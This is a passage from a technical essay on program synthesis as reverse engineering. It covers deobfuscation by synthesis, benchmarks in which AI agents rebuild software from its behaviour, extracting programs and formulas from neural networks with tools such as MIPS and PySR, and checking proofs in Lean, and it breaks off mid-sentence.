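A constraint solver can prove that a group of gates adds two numbers, but only after an analyst guesses that it might. *Program synthesis* automates the guess by searching for a program that meets a specification. If the specification is "do what this artifact does", the search is a form of reverse engineering. It produces a reconstruction, which may or may not explain anything about the original.

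### What the search needs

Every synthesis method has three parts. The *specification* states what the program must do. It can be a logical formula, a list of inputs with their correct outputs, or an existing program whose behaviour the new one must copy. The *language* is the set of programs the search may consider. A small language makes the search faster but may not contain a program that meets the specification. The *search procedure* determines which programs to try and in what order. It might list them from shortest to longest, use a constraint solver, make random changes to promising candidates, or generate candidates with a language model.

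The number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length. If a program has ten lines and each line can be any of 20 instructions, there are

$$20^{10} \approx 10^{13}$$

programs, or about 10 trillion. A computer that tested a billion of them a second would finish in just under three hours. For programs of twenty lines, it would need about 3.3 billion years.

### Learning from counterexamples

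Testing every candidate program on every input is wasteful, because a few well-chosen inputs can rule out most candidates. Many synthesis tools therefore alternate between two steps. The first searches for a program that fits all the examples collected so far, and the second searches for an input on which that program is wrong. The tool adds any such input, called a *counterexample*, to the examples.

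Suppose we can run the leap-year program but can't see its code, and we have somehow guessed its general form:

```
year % 4 == 0 and (year % B != 0 or year % C == 0)
```

If `B` and `C` can each be any number from 1 to 32, the language contains 1,024 programs. Here the checker compares each proposal with the original, starting at year 1, and stops at the first difference.

| Round | Proposed B | Proposed C | First wrong year | Original's answer |
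|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 20 | leap |
| 2 | 25 | 8 | 200 | not leap |
| 3 | 25 | 3 | 300 | not leap |
| 4 | 25 | 7 | 400 | leap |
| 5 | 25 | 16 | none | |

The searcher could have proposed other numbers in the early rounds, but after round 3 only one value of `B` is possible. Since 200 and 300 aren't leap years, `B` must divide both and `C` must divide neither. That leaves 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 20 and 25 for `B`. All of these except 25 also divide 20, so with any of them the program could call 20 a leap year only if `C` divided 20 too. But then `C` would also divide 200, so `B` must be 25. The year 400 similarly leaves only one value for `C`, so four examples rule out 1,023 of the 1,024 programs.

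The result is correct for every year because the checker tried all 9,999. When there are too many inputs to try, a solver can do the checking if it has the original's code or a formula for what the program should do. Without either, the checker can only run the original on some of the inputs, so it may miss a counterexample.

The loop recovered the numbers 25 and 16 only because the range stopped at 32. If the range had gone up to 400, the numbers in the calendar rule, 100 and 400, would have fitted just as well, and the loop could not have determined which pair the original used.

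### Recovering expressions from obscured code

Authors of malware and copy protection often obscure their code on purpose. They might replace `x + y` with

```
(x ^ y) + 2 * (x & y)
```

where `^` is XOR and `&` is AND, both applied bit by bit. The first part adds the digits without carrying, and the second part supplies the carries. For 5 and 3, it gives 6 + 2 × 1 = 8. By repeating such replacements, a tool can turn one addition into pages of arithmetic. This defeats an analyst who reads the code, but it doesn't change the behaviour, so a method that only runs the code isn't affected by its length.

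Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010) used this idea in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*. Their tool receives a set of components, such as additions and shifts, and a solver works out how to connect them. Once the solver finds a program that fits the examples, it looks for a second that also fits but gives a different output on some input. The tool runs the obscured code on that input, and the output rules out at least one of the two programs. It stops when no second program exists. In one test, a loop full of misleading conditions turned out to multiply its input by 45. The tool replaced it with four lines that compute 4x + x = 5x and then 8 × 5x + 5x = 45x.

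The result is correct only if the components can build the true function. If they can't, the tool may find no program, or it may stop at one that fits every example so far but is wrong on other inputs.

Later tools could handle harder cases, but without the solver's guarantee. *Syntia* (Blazytko, Contag and colleagues, 2017) collects inputs and outputs from a stretch of obscured code and builds an expression step by step, spending more time on partial expressions whose outputs are close to the recorded ones. It recovered 489 of 500 randomly generated expressions. Its success rate was above 94 per cent on the arithmetic routines of two commercial protection products.

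These successes depend on the hidden expression being short. An encryption routine has no short equivalent, so running it many times won't reveal one. Sampling can also miss an unusual value that triggers different behaviour, as fuzzing can. *Search-Based Local Black-Box Deobfuscation* (Menguy, Bardin and colleagues, 2021) proposed defences that exploit these weaknesses. One makes each routine compute a more complicated function. Another merges several routines into one that chooses between them, so the samples mix their behaviour. The analyst also has to decide where each stretch of code begins and ends, which requires some analysis of the code itself.

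### Rebuilding whole programs

Language models have made it possible to attempt much larger programs. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these models can rebuild real software from its behaviour. An AI agent gets an executable and its documentation and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The median original program has 8,635 lines of code, and the largest has about 2.7 million.

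The agent can run the executable freely but can't read the file, so decompilers, disassemblers and even searches for text strings fail. It has no internet access, can use any programming language, and has up to 1,000 steps and six hours. The designers blocked decompilation to measure how well models build software from scratch.

Hidden tests then compare the two programs' printed output, exit codes and effects on files. Another agent, which had access to the source code, wrote these tests to run as many lines of it as possible. In a sample of 100 projects, the tests ran 79.7 per cent of the lines on average, compared with 56.8 per cent for the projects' own tests. There are 248,853 tests in all. A program counts as solved only if it passes all of its tests.

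None of the nine models in the original study solved a task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 per cent of the tests on 3 per cent of the tasks. The *ProgramBench* (2026) leaderboard of 11 May, five days after the paper's date, already had a first solution:

| Model and reasoning setting | Solved | At least 95% of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 0.5% | 5.0% |
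| Claude Opus 4.7, extra high | 0% | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, default | 0% | 3.0% |

Half a per cent is one task out of 200. These scores describe models from the spring of 2026, and several stronger models have come out since. The difference between the two GPT-5.5 rows suggests that the amount of work the models did partly limited their scores. In the original study, 98.1 per cent of runs ended because the agent chose to submit its program, not because it ran out of time or steps. GPT-5.4 used a median of 17 commands per task and typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single step.

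A program that passes 95 per cent of the tests may still have serious faults, and a single failure can be a sign of one. Many tests check simple things, such as whether the program accepts a particular option. For the task with the most tests, even a 99 per cent pass rate would leave about 146 failures.

### Are the tasks fair?

Some behaviour is almost impossible to discover by running a program. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* gives a backdoor as the extreme case, since an agent has no reason to try the one string that triggers it. The essay also claims that the tests for a real task, a biological sequence tool called seqtk, use two of its commands that the documentation doesn't mention. Yang and colleagues had checked all 200 tasks and reported no tests of undocumented commands, so if the essay is right, their check missed some. Vetto, a company that makes similar tasks and so has a commercial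 interest in finding problems, lists more in *ProgramBench Vetted*, including duplicated tests and ways to score without doing the work.

People would struggle too. A commenter on the essay had tried to rebuild programs by hand for a similar benchmark and didn't think they had ever got a perfect score. Most programs have bugs, and an exact copy must reproduce them, so the commenter sometimes had to make a clean design messier to get the same wrong output.

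That other benchmark is MirrorCode, which the research organisation Epoch AI describes in O'Connell's *MirrorCode* (2026). It also requires agents to match a program's output without seeing its source, but its makers put more effort into removing unfair programs and allow much larger budgets. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56 per cent of the tasks. It rebuilt one program, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The researchers estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. On ProgramBench, the same model spent an average of $3.81 per task. No model solved any of MirrorCode's largest programs, although an agent worked on one of them for 19 days.

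So the very low early scores on ProgramBench are poor evidence that models can't rebuild software from its behaviour. Both benchmarks use public programs that the models may have seen in training, which could make the scores too high. Yang and colleagues tested for this by forbidding the models from using the programming language of the original program. The two strongest Claude models did worse, but all three GPT models did better, so memory of the source code doesn't seem to explain most of the results.

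### The same behaviour from different code

A high score on these benchmarks doesn't mean the agent has found out how the original program works. Yang and colleagues compared the structure of the rebuilt and original programs in the 207 runs that passed at least 75 per cent of the tests. The rebuilt programs had medians of 1,173 lines and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. The four models they examined in detail wrote longer functions than the original programmers, but only 10 to 29 per cent as many. Part of the difference in length may be due to missing features, since many of the rebuilt programs failed some tests.

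Across all runs, only half the programs were in the same language as the original. An engineer could learn very little from such a copy about how the original stores its data or where it might have a security flaw.

Agents that can read the binary produce a program much closer to the original. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026) reports that the security company Intezer had AI agents rebuild the malware TinyTurla-NG. A tool that compares the structure of binaries found counterparts for 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions and rated the two files 92.8 per cent similar. Intezer's researchers caution that this score is only "a statement about shape", and they checked behaviour separately by comparing the functions one by one. The test covered one program of about 3,100 lines, and the agents used newer models than those in the ProgramBench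 study, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But such a close structural match would be very unlikely if the agents had seen only the malware's behaviour.

### Networks made from known programs

Like Intezer, researchers who study a neural network can read the whole file. To find out whether software could translate that file back into a program, it helps to start with networks whose program is known.

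Tracr, a tool released by DeepMind researchers in 2023, makes such networks. It compiles programs into the weights of a transformer without any training. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do. This one reverses a sequence:

```
target = length - 1 - index
flip   = select(index, target, ==)
output = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

In a three-letter word with positions numbered from 0, the first line calculates that position 0 should read from position 2. The second line marks that position, and the third copies the letter there. Tracr turns `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head and the arithmetic into the layers between heads.

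One researcher generated random RASP programs, compiled them into transformer weights with Tracr, and used about 550,000 of the resulting program-weight pairs to train another transformer to decompile the weights back into programs. About 26 per cent of its answers were identical to the original program, and 73 per cent gave the same outputs when run. Many of the differences were harmless, such as two independent lines in a different order.

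This is a good success rate, but the networks were unusually easy to read. Tracr's weights are mostly zeros, with the rest in regular patterns, and each variable is stored separately. Trained networks lack this structure, and they often store several features in overlapping directions. The decompiler also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiled. If larger networks required the same ratio, a decompiler for a leading language model would be too expensive to build.

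### Programs from trained networks

*Opening the AI black box* introduced MIPS in 2024, a method that extracts programs from networks that have learned a task from examples. It uses small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a short list of numbers, called the *hidden state*, as their memory.

In binary addition, for example, the network receives one digit of each number at a time, starting with the lowest, and has to output the digits of the sum. MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can learn the task. It then tries to replace the decimal values of the network's hidden states with whole numbers. For addition, the network has to store whether there is a carry, which takes only a 0 or a 1. Once the states are whole numbers, MIPS can tabulate the next state and output for each combination of state and input. Finally, it searches for short formulas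 that fit the table and writes them as Python code.

For the carry, this table has eight rows and is the same as the full adder's. The program that MIPS produced adds the two digits and the carry, then passes on a new carry, as people do on paper. MIPS derived this program from the network's intermediate values rather than from its outputs alone, so the program is evidence of how the network does the task.

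MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The benchmark included only tasks that a recurrent network could learn, so the 30 failures occurred in extracting the program, not in training the network. The method works only if the hidden states fit a regular grid of whole numbers and the resulting table has a simple formula. Both conditions are reasonable to expect of a network that adds binary digits, but not of one that recognises faces.

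*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) applies a related idea to small trained transformers. The method rewrites the whole network as an equivalent but very long program in a RASP-like language, then removes parts of the program and tests by intervention whether the rest still behaves the same. This often left a short, readable program when the transformer also worked on sequences longer than those it was trained on. A transformer that fails on longer sequences may not contain a simple general program. The tasks were simple algorithms and artificial languages, so the result doesn't extend to models that write English.

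### Does interpretability inherit the difficulty of synthesis?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023) that explaining a network mechanistically amounts to program synthesis, which is known to be hard. The goal is to find a human-readable program that computes the same thing as the network. If finding a twenty-line program from its behaviour can take billions of years, finding the program inside a large network the same way looks hopeless.

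The obvious reply is that a researcher can see inside the network. This can make an enormous difference. Take the ten-line program with 20 choices per line. If only its final output is visible, there are about 10 trillion candidates. If the value after each line is also visible, and identifies that line, the researcher can search for the lines one at a time. That takes at most

$$10 \times 20 = 200$$

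tries. MIPS gains from the hidden states in this way, since it has to find a formula for only one step of the computation instead of the whole sequence.

Still, the measured advantage is modest so far. GPT-4 solved 30 of the same 62 tasks, only two fewer than MIPS, by writing programs from examples of inputs and outputs without seeing any weights. But MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 couldn't, so access to the network revealed programs that a model of that time didn't guess from the examples. Together they solved 43. Current models would probably guess many more of the programs.

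The saving also requires knowing which numbers inside the network are the intermediate values. A small recurrent network keeps them all in its hidden state. In a large transformer, an intermediate value may lie along a direction across thousands of neurons that overlaps with the directions for many other values, and finding these directions is an unsolved search problem. Someone who misidentifies the intermediate values will then look for formulas that connect meaningless quantities.

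There may also be no short program to find. A language model can name the capital of nearly every country, and no formula produces those names from the countries, so any program with the same ability has to contain the list. A program that replaced the whole model would have to contain a vast number of such lists. Access to the weights could help someone find such a program, but couldn't make it short. Complexity theory also sets limits on some searches that no method can overcome.

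Casper's argument is therefore strongest against attempts to recover a network's program from its outputs alone. It is weaker against methods that use the network's internal values, though these have worked only on tiny networks or simple tasks. Interpretability is also more demanding than synthesis in one way, because a synthesiser may return any program with the right behaviour, while an explanation has to match the network's own steps. This requirement makes wrong answers easier to catch. If an extracted program uses a certain number in the network as the carry, a researcher can change that number from 0 to 1 and check whether the next digit of the sum changes as it would in the program.

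## Symbolic regression: searching for a formula that fits

The leap-year program gives an exact answer for every year, so a synthesis tool can discard a candidate after one mistake. Measurements contain errors, so even a correct law will differ slightly from most measurements. *Symbolic regression* therefore searches for a short formula that fits the data closely. Scientists have used it to study cloud cover, electron transfer in materials and international trade, as Cranmer reports in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023).

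### Error against length

The search starts from $N$ examples, each with some input values $x_i$ and a measured result $y_i$. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, write the usual objective as

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L(h(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\,\Omega(h)\right).$$

Here $h$ is a candidate from the set $\mathcal H$ of allowed formulas, $\mathcal L$ measures how far the prediction of $h$ is from the measurement, $\Omega(h)$ is the length of $h$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for extra length. A common measure of length is the number of variables, constants and operations, so $3.09\times a$ has length 3.

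The table lists the six planets known to Johannes Kepler, with each planet's average distance from the Sun, as a multiple of the Earth's, and the time it takes to complete an orbit.

| Planet | Distance $a$ | Period $P$ (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.45 |

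A search for a formula that gives the period from the distance could find these candidates:

| Formula for $P$ | Length | Average error (years) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 4.53 | |
| $3.09\times a$ | 3 | 1.95 | 0.42 |
| $a\times\sqrt a$ | 4 | 0.0019 | 6.96 |
| $0.99993\times a\times\sqrt a$ | 6 | 0.0014 | 0.15 |

The formula with the lowest total depends on $\lambda$. At 0.1, it is $a\times\sqrt a$, with a total of about 0.40. At 2, the penalty for length is large enough that plain $a$ has the lowest total, 6.53. Many programs avoid choosing a value of $\lambda$ in advance by keeping the most accurate formula of each length. Plotting error against length then gives a curve of best trade-offs, called the *Pareto front*.

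Someone still has to pick a formula from the curve. PySR, the open-source program that Cranmer developed, scores each one by how much it reduces the error for its extra length:

$$\text{score}_j=-\frac{\log(\text{error}_j/\text{error}_{j-1})}{\text{length}_j-\text{length}_{j-1}}.$$

The score is highest for $a\times\sqrt a$. The extra constant in the last formula reduces the average error by about four hours, which is less than the rounding in the periods of Jupiter and Saturn.

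### How evolution finds Kepler's third law

PySR doesn't try every formula in order. It breeds them, starting by default with 40 separate populations of 1,000 short random formulas. With the planets as data, one population might develop like this:

1. The program picks a few formulas at random and compares them. $2\times a$ has an average error of 2.56 years, $a+3.2$ has 5.48 and $a\times a$ has 12.89, so $2\times a$ probably wins.
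2. It copies the winner and makes a random change, such as replacing an operation, inserting a new one or deleting part of the formula. The copy replaces the oldest formula in the population, not the worst, so that one early success doesn't take over.
3. Occasionally it picks two winners and swaps parts between them.
4. After many such changes, it simplifies the formulas and adjusts their constants. $2\times a$ becomes $3.09\times a$, and the error falls to 1.95 years.
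5. It records the best formula of each length, copies some formulas from one population to another, and starts the next round.

Getting from $3.09\times a$ to the right answer by single changes is difficult. Replacing 3.09 with $a$ gives $a\times a$, which is far less accurate, so the program would probably reject it before a later change could add the square root. (PySR accepts some changes for the worse, mostly early in each round.) A swap can avoid this step. If the other formula is $4\times\sqrt a$, exchanging 3.09 for $\sqrt a$ produces $\sqrt a\times a$, and the average error drops to about 16 hours. By default, 1 per cent of steps are swaps, or about 3,000 of the 300,000 steps per population in each round.

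Squaring both sides of $P=a\sqrt a$ gives

$$P^2=a^3,$$

which is Kepler's third law.

The program doesn't simplify after every change because a redundant formula can be a useful intermediate stage. For example, $x\times x-x\times x$ equals zero, but changing one $x$ to $y$ gives $x\times x-x\times y$, which may be part of the answer.

### Other ways to search

In the late 1970s, a program called BACON rediscovered simple physical laws from idealised data. In 2007, Bongard and Lipson described this kind of search as the automated reverse engineering of systems that change over time. Schmidt and Lipson published a paper in 2009 on extracting natural laws from experimental data. Their work led to Eureqa, a program that Cranmer credits with helping to make the method practical for noisy measurements.

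AI Feynman, which Udrescu and Tegmark introduced in 2020, first looks for ways to make the problem smaller. One is symmetry. The gravitational force between two objects on a line depends only on the distance between them, so moving both by the same amount changes nothing. A program that notices this can replace two position variables with their difference. Another is separability. If an unknown function is a product $g(x)\,h(y)$, then

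$$f(1,1)\,f(2,2)=f(1,2)\,f(2,1),$$

and the same holds for any other pair of values. If the data pass this test, the program can search for $g$ and $h$ separately.

Some newer methods train a transformer on many formulas and their data, so that it can produce a formula for new data almost immediately. The transformer may depend heavily on the range of numbers in its training data. Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested three such systems on $x^2$, which they recovered much less often when the sample points were outside that range.

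General-purpose language models have the advantage of some scientific knowledge. *LLM-SR* has a model write the outline of an equation as a short Python function. A program fits the constants, and the model then revises its best attempts. *LaSR* has a model describe in words what the successful formulas have in common, and uses these descriptions to guide PySR. In *SGA*, a model proposes a physical law and a simulation fits its constants.

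### How often the exact law comes back

A researcher who generates data from a known formula has the ground truth and can check whether the search recovers it. PySR's results vary greatly between such tests:

| Test | Formulas and data | PySR's success |
|---|---|---|
| Cranmer's test | 9 historical laws, original or simulated noisy data, 5 runs each | 35 of 45 runs |
| Kahlmeyer and colleagues | 1,000 secret formulas, default settings | 29% |
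| *Func-JEPA* (2026) | 64 noise-free samples per formula | 3% |

In Cranmer's test, PySR found Kepler's third law and six other laws in all five runs of each. It never found Planck's law of radiation or Rydberg's formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen. Cranmer wrote both PySR and the test, and notes that his program probably ran more reliably than those he knew less well. A run also counted as a success if the law was anywhere on the curve of trade-offs, which is more generous than requiring one final answer.

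The secret formulas are harder and leave less room for tuning. Of the other programs Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested, gplearn recovered 5 per cent and the remaining three almost none. They tested no method guided by a language model.

The length of a formula has the largest effect on whether symbolic regression can find it. PySR recovered almost all physics formulas with one to three operations, but almost none with more than 13. Additional variables also make the search harder. If a formula has five places for a variable, a single variable can fill them in only one way, but ten variables can fill them in 100,000 ways.

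Results vary on how much noise hurts PySR. Kahlmeyer and colleagues saw its recovery rate decline steadily as they added noise, while in *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026) the rate fell towards zero. These tests used different formulas and settings. PySR did well on Cranmer's noisy data, so noise alone doesn't always make it fail.

Scores based on accuracy can look much better. *MorphingNet* (2026) describes a method that closely fits 97 per cent of the 130 noise-free problems with known formulas in SRBench, a widely used benchmark, and 70 per cent at the highest noise level. But before a later step that tries to recover the structure, its typical formula for noise-free data has 59 operations and 216 constants, which makes it much too long to read as a law.

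Deciding whether an answer is right can be hard, because two formulas may look different and still be equal. No procedure can decide equality for every pair of formulas. *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports that algebra software rejected too many correct answers, and Cranmer checked his results by eye for a similar reason. Kahlmeyer and colleagues instead compare the answer with the correct formula at 1,000 random points. They also accept an answer that is off only by a constant factor or offset, so $3a\sqrt a$ would count as Kepler's law.

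### Famous equations in disguise

A language model may have seen Kepler's law thousands of times. If it proposes $P^2=a^3$ for a table with columns called "period" and "distance", it might not have used the numbers at all. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this with a small language model. On textbook physics equations, the model's error dropped sharply within the first few attempts, which suggests memory more than gradual discovery.

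LLM-SRBench contains 239 problems designed to make it less useful for a language model to remember known formulas. In 111 of them, the formula to find is a physics equation solved for one of its inputs. Kinetic energy, $E=\tfrac12mv^2$, might become $v=\sqrt{2E/m}$. The benchmark excludes any problem that a language model could solve without data. The other 128 combine familiar scientific terms with invented ones, such as a chemical reaction rate that includes $kA^2/(1+\beta A^4)$.

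Each method could call its language model 1,000 times per problem. The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini on the 111 disguised equations. An answer has the correct form if it matches the true equation apart from its constants.

| Method | Correct form | Within 10% at every test point |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without data | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| SGA | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| LaSR | 6.3% | 50.5% |
| LLM-SR | 31.5% | 39.6% |

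LaSR's formulas fitted about half of the problems well, but only 6 per cent had the right form. On the equations with invented terms, the best success rate ranged from 10 per cent in physics to 28 per cent in materials science. GPT-4o judged whether the forms matched and agreed with human judges in 94.6 per cent of 130 cases.

The methods did worse on the disguised equations than on originals of the same length, so the disguise itself made a difference. But all three language models in the study were small or old by current standards, so 31.5 per cent is a poor guide to what newer ones could do. The disguise also does not rule out memory completely. *A-SR* (2026), which uses the same benchmark for its own method, points out that a rearranged equation can keep recognisable parts and that the problem description also gives hints.

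### From a network to a formula

The data can also come from a neural network. *Distillation* into formulas means recording the inputs and outputs of part of a network, then searching for a formula that produces the same outputs from the same inputs.

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues did this with networks that had learned to predict how particles move. They used a *graph network*, in which one function computes a "message" for each pair of particles, and a second function turns the sum of the messages a particle receives into its acceleration. This structure matches the physics, where a particle's acceleration depends on the sum of the forces from all the others.

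A network with 100 numbers in each message predicted the motion, but its messages were almost unrelated to the true forces. The researchers then restricted the messages, either by giving each one only two or three numbers, to match the dimensions of the space, or by penalising large values during training, which pushed most of the 100 numbers towards zero. With two or three numbers, the true forces accounted for at least 94.7 per cent of the variation in the messages. The penalty worked equally well for springs and gravity-like forces but failed for charged particles, where the true forces accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation.

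Next they used Eureqa to find formulas for the messages. For a force that weakens with the square of the distance, one result was

$$\frac{0.021\,\Delta x\,m_2-0.077\,\Delta y\,m_2}{r^3},$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the separations in two directions, $r$ is the distance and $m_2$ is the other particle's mass. Dividing a separation by $r^3$ gives a direction and a strength proportional to $1/r^2$, so this is the right law, seen along a tilted axis. The search didn't always succeed, particularly when the messages still contained too many numbers.

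Splitting the network into two functions also made the search much smaller, as the hidden states did for MIPS. If each function has a billion candidates, searching for them separately means checking two billion formulas instead of $10^{18}$ combinations.

The method also produced a new formula. The researchers trained a graph network on a simulation with 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter, to predict how much extra matter surrounds each one. The formula they extracted had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. They then repeated the training without the halos in the densest regions and tested on those:

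| | Error on training data | Error on the densest regions |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula generalised better than the network it came from, which makes it more useful to an astronomer but also means it doesn't describe the network faithfully. In the densest regions the network makes large errors that the formula doesn't reproduce, so the formula would mispredict the network's behaviour there. The researchers had also refitted the formula's constants to the simulation data instead of the network's output.

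### Formulas for parts of a language model

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, tried the same approach on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 28 layers. They used formulas to replace the part of a layer that processes each token separately. This part has far too many inputs for a formula search, so they compressed its inputs to 32 numbers and its outputs to eight, and fitted one formula to each of the eight.

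Replacing the layer that mattered least made the model 2.4 per cent faster and raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.44. Replacing four layers made it 9.8 per cent faster and raised perplexity by up to three points. Most of the increase in perplexity came from the compression, since running the original layers on compressed values did about as much harm as replacing them, or more.

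The formulas are therefore workable substitutes for a few of the less important layers, but they explain very little, because each of the 32 inputs is a mixture of many activations and nobody knows what it stands for. In the particle network, the formula was informative because its variables were masses and distances. To be informative, a formula for part of a language model would also need variables with known meanings, so someone would have to identify the features first.

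Tan and colleagues also fitted formulas to the answers that another small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gave to arithmetic problems. For multiplication, the selected formula was

$$x_0x_1+\frac{x_1}{1.66-31.3\sin(x_0)}.$$

They interpret the second term as a systematic error in the model's arithmetic. This is possible, but the term may fit only some scattered mistakes, because the search used the model's answers and not its internal steps. The plain product was also on the trade-off curve, but the selection rule did not select it.

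Results are better when the network's design keeps its parts simple. *Weights to Code* (2026) describes a transformer in which each arithmetic part receives only a few numbers. PySR could recover exact expressions such as $2u_1+u_2$ from these parts. Tan and colleagues warn that an ordinary network may spread one function over several parts. No single part then has a meaningful formula.

### Why the search can fail

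*Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) proves that the general problem belongs to a class for which nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof concerns the hardest cases, so a program may still find Kepler's law quickly. But it makes a failed search poor evidence that no short formula exists.

Sometimes it's impossible to tell from the data which of two formulas is right. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of $x^2$ and $x^2+\log x$. At $x=1{,}000$, the first is a million and the second is only about 7 more, so a small amount of noise hides the difference. More computing power can't help, but measurements at small values of $x$ might.

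Random search adds another uncertainty, since two runs on the same data can return different formulas. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) deals with this by running 50 separate searches on one small network and counting how often each component appears. A component that appears in many runs is less likely to be an accident of one run, although all 50 runs could share the same mistake.

Some functions have no short formula, such as the mapping from countries to capitals that a language model has to store. Many others are partly regular. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (2026) predicts the properties of molecules and materials using formulas for the main relationships, but it also keeps predictive information that doesn't fit easily into them. The formulas therefore cover only part of what the network has learned.

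### What a short formula leaves out

Cranmer's nine laws include Bode's law, which gives the distances of the planets as

$$a=0.4+0.3\times2^n.$$

PySR recovered Bode's law in all five runs, just as it did Kepler's law. Both formulas are short and fit the planets known in Kepler's time well, but only Kepler's law also holds for Neptune. Bode's law puts Neptune at 38.8 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the true figure is 30.1. Kepler's law, given the true distance, predicts a period of 164.9 years, which is within about a month of the real one. No one could have told which formula to trust from their length or their fit to the earlier planets.

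Kepler's law has a gap of its own. Jupiter's moon Io is 0.00282 times as far from Jupiter as the Earth is from the Sun. The formula $P=a\sqrt a$ gives it a period of 1.3 hours, but Io takes about 42. Newton's theory of gravity gives the full relationship as

$$P^2=\frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\,a^3,$$

where $G$ is a constant and $M$ is the mass of the body at the centre. All six planets orbit the same Sun, so $M$ never changes in the table, and no search of that table could have discovered that it matters. The same can happen with a formula fitted to a neural network. If an input never varied in the recorded examples, the formula will leave it out, however much the network depends on it.

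## Machine-checked proof as a form of complete explanation

A mathematical proof covers even the cases that nobody has tried, whereas a formula that fits six planets may fail for the seventh. Running the leap-year program on all 9,999 years can confirm that it agrees with the calendar rule for those years, but a proof can show that the two agree for every whole number.

A *proof assistant* such as Lean is software that checks proofs like this. It needs a *formal statement* of the claim, written in a language with exact rules. In Lean, the claim about leap years could be:

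```lean
theorem leap_rule (y : Nat) :
    (y % 4 = 0 ∧ (y % 25 ≠ 0 ∨ y % 16 = 0)) ↔
    (y % 4 = 0 ∧ (y % 100 ≠ 0 ∨ y % 400 = 0))
```

`Nat` means that `y` is a whole number, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ↔ means that the two sides are always true or false together. The program is on the first side and the calendar rule on the second. In words, the proof goes like this:

1. If 4 doesn't divide `y`, both sides are false, so suppose that it does.
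2. Because 4 and 25 have no common factor, 25 divides `y` exactly when 100 does. If neither does, both sides are true.
3. If both do, the first side depends on whether 16 divides `y`, and the second on whether 400 does. Because 16 and 25 have no common factor and 16 × 25 = 400, the answers are the same.

Lean's kernel checks that every step follows from a rule of logic or an earlier theorem, such as the one about common factors used in steps 2 and 3. Unlike the table of 9,999 answers, this proof also explains why the program can use 25 and 16 instead of 100 and 400.

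### Why finding a proof is harder than checking it

The time needed to check a proof depends mostly on its length. Someone looking for a proof has to choose each step, so the number of possibilities grows very quickly with length, as it does in program synthesis. Some steps have infinitely many options. In one proof, an early OpenAI model had to name a number at which a function differs from a straight line. It chose 0, but it could have tried any real number.

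*Automated theorem provers* are programs that search for proofs by applying fixed rules. Their speed depends heavily on their settings. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that one prover first found after several hours. With better settings, the same prover found a proof in 0.2 seconds.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if $a^2+b^2=c^2$, as 3, 4 and 5 do. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that if we colour every whole number red or blue, some triple will have a single colour. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that a colouring that avoids this exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

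They turned the question into a formula for a constraint solver, with one true-or-false variable for each number, where true means red. Each triple adds the condition that its three variables can't all have the same value. The colouring up to 7,824 is easy to check because it is a single list. To show that none exists up to 7,825, the solver had to rule out every possibility. This took 800 processor cores about two days and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which the researchers compressed into a 68-gigabyte certificate.

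Checking a proof of this length takes a lot of computation, even though each step is easy. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check, using a checker that had been proved correct. This check took 2,608 days of processor time, while regenerating the proof took 508. It couldn't show that the formula expresses the original question correctly.

### Twenty-two million implications

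The Equational Theories Project, which Bolan and colleagues took part in, set out to answer every question of a certain kind. It studied *magmas*, sets with an operation ∘ that combines any two elements into one. Addition of whole numbers is an example. The commutative law, $x\circ y=y\circ x$, is one of 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. For each ordered pair of different laws, the project asked whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. This gives

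$$4{,}694\times 4{,}693=22{,}028{,}942$$

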